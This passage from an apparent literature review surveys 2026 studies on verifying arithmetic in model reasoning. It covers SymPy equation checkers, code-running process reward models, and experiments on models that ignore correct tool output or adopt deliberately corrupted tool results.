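Two 2026 projects recompute written equations with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, used it to choose training data. In each of five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was trained on those that passed a filter. One filter required only a correct final answer. The stricter one also recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and enforced simple constraints such as whole numbers of people. For example, the stricter filter rejects a solution that writes 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends at the correct answer, 45.

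After five rounds, test accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.8% with the answer-only filter and to 91.0% with the stricter one. This is some of the best evidence that a wrong number in the steps matters for training even when the answer is right. But Zhang did not test the arithmetic check separately from the others, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that check.

The filter also requires only 80% of the equations it can parse to be correct, so a solution with ten such equations can contain two false ones and pass. Its test for unexplained changes ignores changes of less than half, so it doesn't flag a total that moves from 432 to 442.

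It nevertheless rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers in the first round, and Zhang calls these lucky guesses. That seems high, since human annotators for ProcessBench found a faulty step in only 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. The two figures need not match, because different models wrote the solutions and those from Zhang's model may have included more false starts. Zhang also inspected 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimated a false rejection rate of 1.8% to 3.5%. Even so, some of the 34% were probably sound.

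Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, run the check while a model is still writing. A parser picks out each equation as soon as it is complete, and SymPy compares the two sides, substituting sample values for any variables. If the sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a note with the two mismatched values, and the model continues from there.

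They tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest, while token use rose by 6% to 7%. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and the model then corrected its answer in 21% to 51% of those cases.

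The results also suggest that correct answers often contain false equations. The checker flagged more than half of the best model's unassisted answers, but only 37.6% of its answers were wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers were right but contained an equation the checker rejected. Some of these are probably false alarms, because some equations are true only under the problem's assumptions and the checker tests each one in isolation. For the same reason, as Elimelech and colleagues point out, it cannot detect a misread question or a valid calculation from a mistaken premise, as in the copied-number error.

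### Rounding and unwritten calculations

An equation checker needs a tolerance for differences between the stated and computed results. Zhang's tolerance is one millionth, so 20 ÷ 3 = 6.67 counts as an error. A tolerance of 1% would accept it, but would also accept the incorrect 24 × 18 = 433.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a checker that recomputes each result from the numbers written in the solution and accepts it if it is correctly rounded to the number of digits shown. For example, 0.92979 to the power 2/3 is 0.95263 to five decimals, so 0.9526 passes and 0.95300 fails. Using the written numbers also keeps earlier rounding from causing false alarms in later steps. If a solution rounds 10 ÷ 3 to 3.33 and later writes 3.33 × 3 = 10, the checker computes 9.99, which rounds to 10, and accepts the step. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it read in the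 benchmark's 2,250 reference solutions. This is good evidence that it rarely rejects correct work, but it doesn't measure how many errors the checker misses.

Calculations that the solution never writes out are harder to check. If a solution states that 24 boxes of 18 make 442 pencils and that 375 remain, there is no equation to recompute. Solving the problem again also gives 375, so that check misses the error too. A strict tracing rule would flag 442, but it would also flag the correct value, 432, because neither number comes from a written calculation.

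Zhang's filter passes any solution in which it finds no equations. By the fifth round, such solutions made up 20.9% of correct-answer solutions from the model trained with the answer-only filter and 11.6% from the one trained with the stricter filter. Passing them by default could teach a model to stop writing equations, but their falling share suggests the opposite happened here. Looser patterns that also read dollar amounts and percentages found about 15% more expressions but still missed phrases like "five times three".

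A language model can translate prose into a form that a program can run. In *AMTFV* (2026), the verifying model writes each calculation it needs as a structured request, and a mathematical toolbox runs it and returns the result before the verification continues. This method can check calculations that a parser can't read, but the model can introduce errors when it translates them. For example, if it translates the sentence about the boxes as 24 × 18 = 432, it corrects the mistake it was supposed to check.

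*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) sorts checks by whether a program could do them. It classes rebuilding the equations from the question as programmable for many problems, and checking units or whether the solution used every stated condition as only partly programmable. In its experiments, the model did all of these checks in words.

### Running code at every step

For each step of a solution, GenPRM, the model that Zhao and colleagues trained, writes an analysis and then code to test the step. An interpreter runs the code, and the PRM reads the output before it scores the step. To measure what each part contributes, the researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter version on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, and reported average F1 scores.

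| What the PRM does before scoring a step | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes code, does not run it | 64.2 |
| Writes code and runs it | 69.6 |
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and code, does not run it | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and code, and runs it | 80.5 |

The model in the first three rows learned from scores or code alone, and the model in the last three learned from both analysis and code. Running the code added 5.4 points when the PRM wrote no analysis and only 0.6 when it did. On the mostly arithmetic GSM8K problems, running the code added nothing to the full version.

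A likely explanation is that a model writing out its analysis already does the arithmetic there, and at this size it usually gets grade-school sums right. T1's first test fits this, since the 3B model could do long sums that the 1B model could not. Code seems to help most when a model is too small to do the sum in writing or doesn't write out its analysis. But these F1 scores cover every kind of error, so the effect on miscalculations alone may be larger than 0.6 points.

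In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect for scientific reasoning in which a model calls tools such as chemistry software or a search for similar proteins. On steps with tool calls from a set of molecular biology questions, an 8-billion-parameter model judged 51% correctly without running the code and 86% when running it (the paper's text gives 81%). Running the code took about 283 seconds per query, mostly spent waiting for outside services. The PRM they built, also called Sci-PRM, judges the code without running it and got 76% right in under a second.

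Part of the 35-point gain comes from how the test was labeled. The researchers automatically marked a step as wrong if its code crashed or timed out, and a judge that runs the code can detect those failures directly. The argument for skipping execution also doesn't apply to worked solutions, where recomputing a product takes milliseconds.

Sci-PRM's other main finding is that judges do worse on steps with tool calls. GPT-5 Mini's F1 was 0.83 on steps without tool calls and 0.53 on steps with them. But random guessing scored 0.61 and 0.35, nearly as wide a gap, so most of the difference may come from the mix of right and wrong steps in each group.

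### When models ignore the result

In T1, the program's output determines whether a solution is kept, whereas in GenPRM the model reads the output and then gives its own verdict, which could contradict the output. The evidence on how models handle such conflicts comes from models solving problems, not judging solutions.

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to run code while they reason, using a language model to review more than 32,000 attempts. In 40% to 60% of the attempts with wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the output of its code, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. In at least 15% of the wrong answers, the code had given the correct result and the model ignored it. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct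 answer, 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning.

Their remedy uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its own code. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is above a threshold, the system prompts the model to trust the output, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models.

Models can also trust code too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the output of a code executor on 300 arithmetic problems. When the altered value was off by 1% to 100%, fourteen models adopted it 35.5% of the time on average, and 33.5% on problems they could solve without the tool. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems on its own but adopted 60.4% of the false values, while Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9%. Models accepted false values more often when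 the sign was unchanged, so they probably noticed an implausible result more easily than a slightly wrong one.

A grader should ideally follow a sound program's output and question a faulty one's, but neither study gives evidence that models can reliably tell the two apart. The simplest safeguard is to require the model to review its work before submitting it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 31 problems and corrupted one tool result in each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When a prompt required the review, both returned to 100%. When the models could choose whether to call a separate checker, they called it in only 26 of 109 trials, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

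The full recovery was partly due to the experiment's design. The problems were easy enough to do without tools, and the fault lasted for only one call, so a model that reran the calculation got the true value. Rerunning a checking program doesn't fix a mistake in its code, so the program for 9 & 2 would print False every time.
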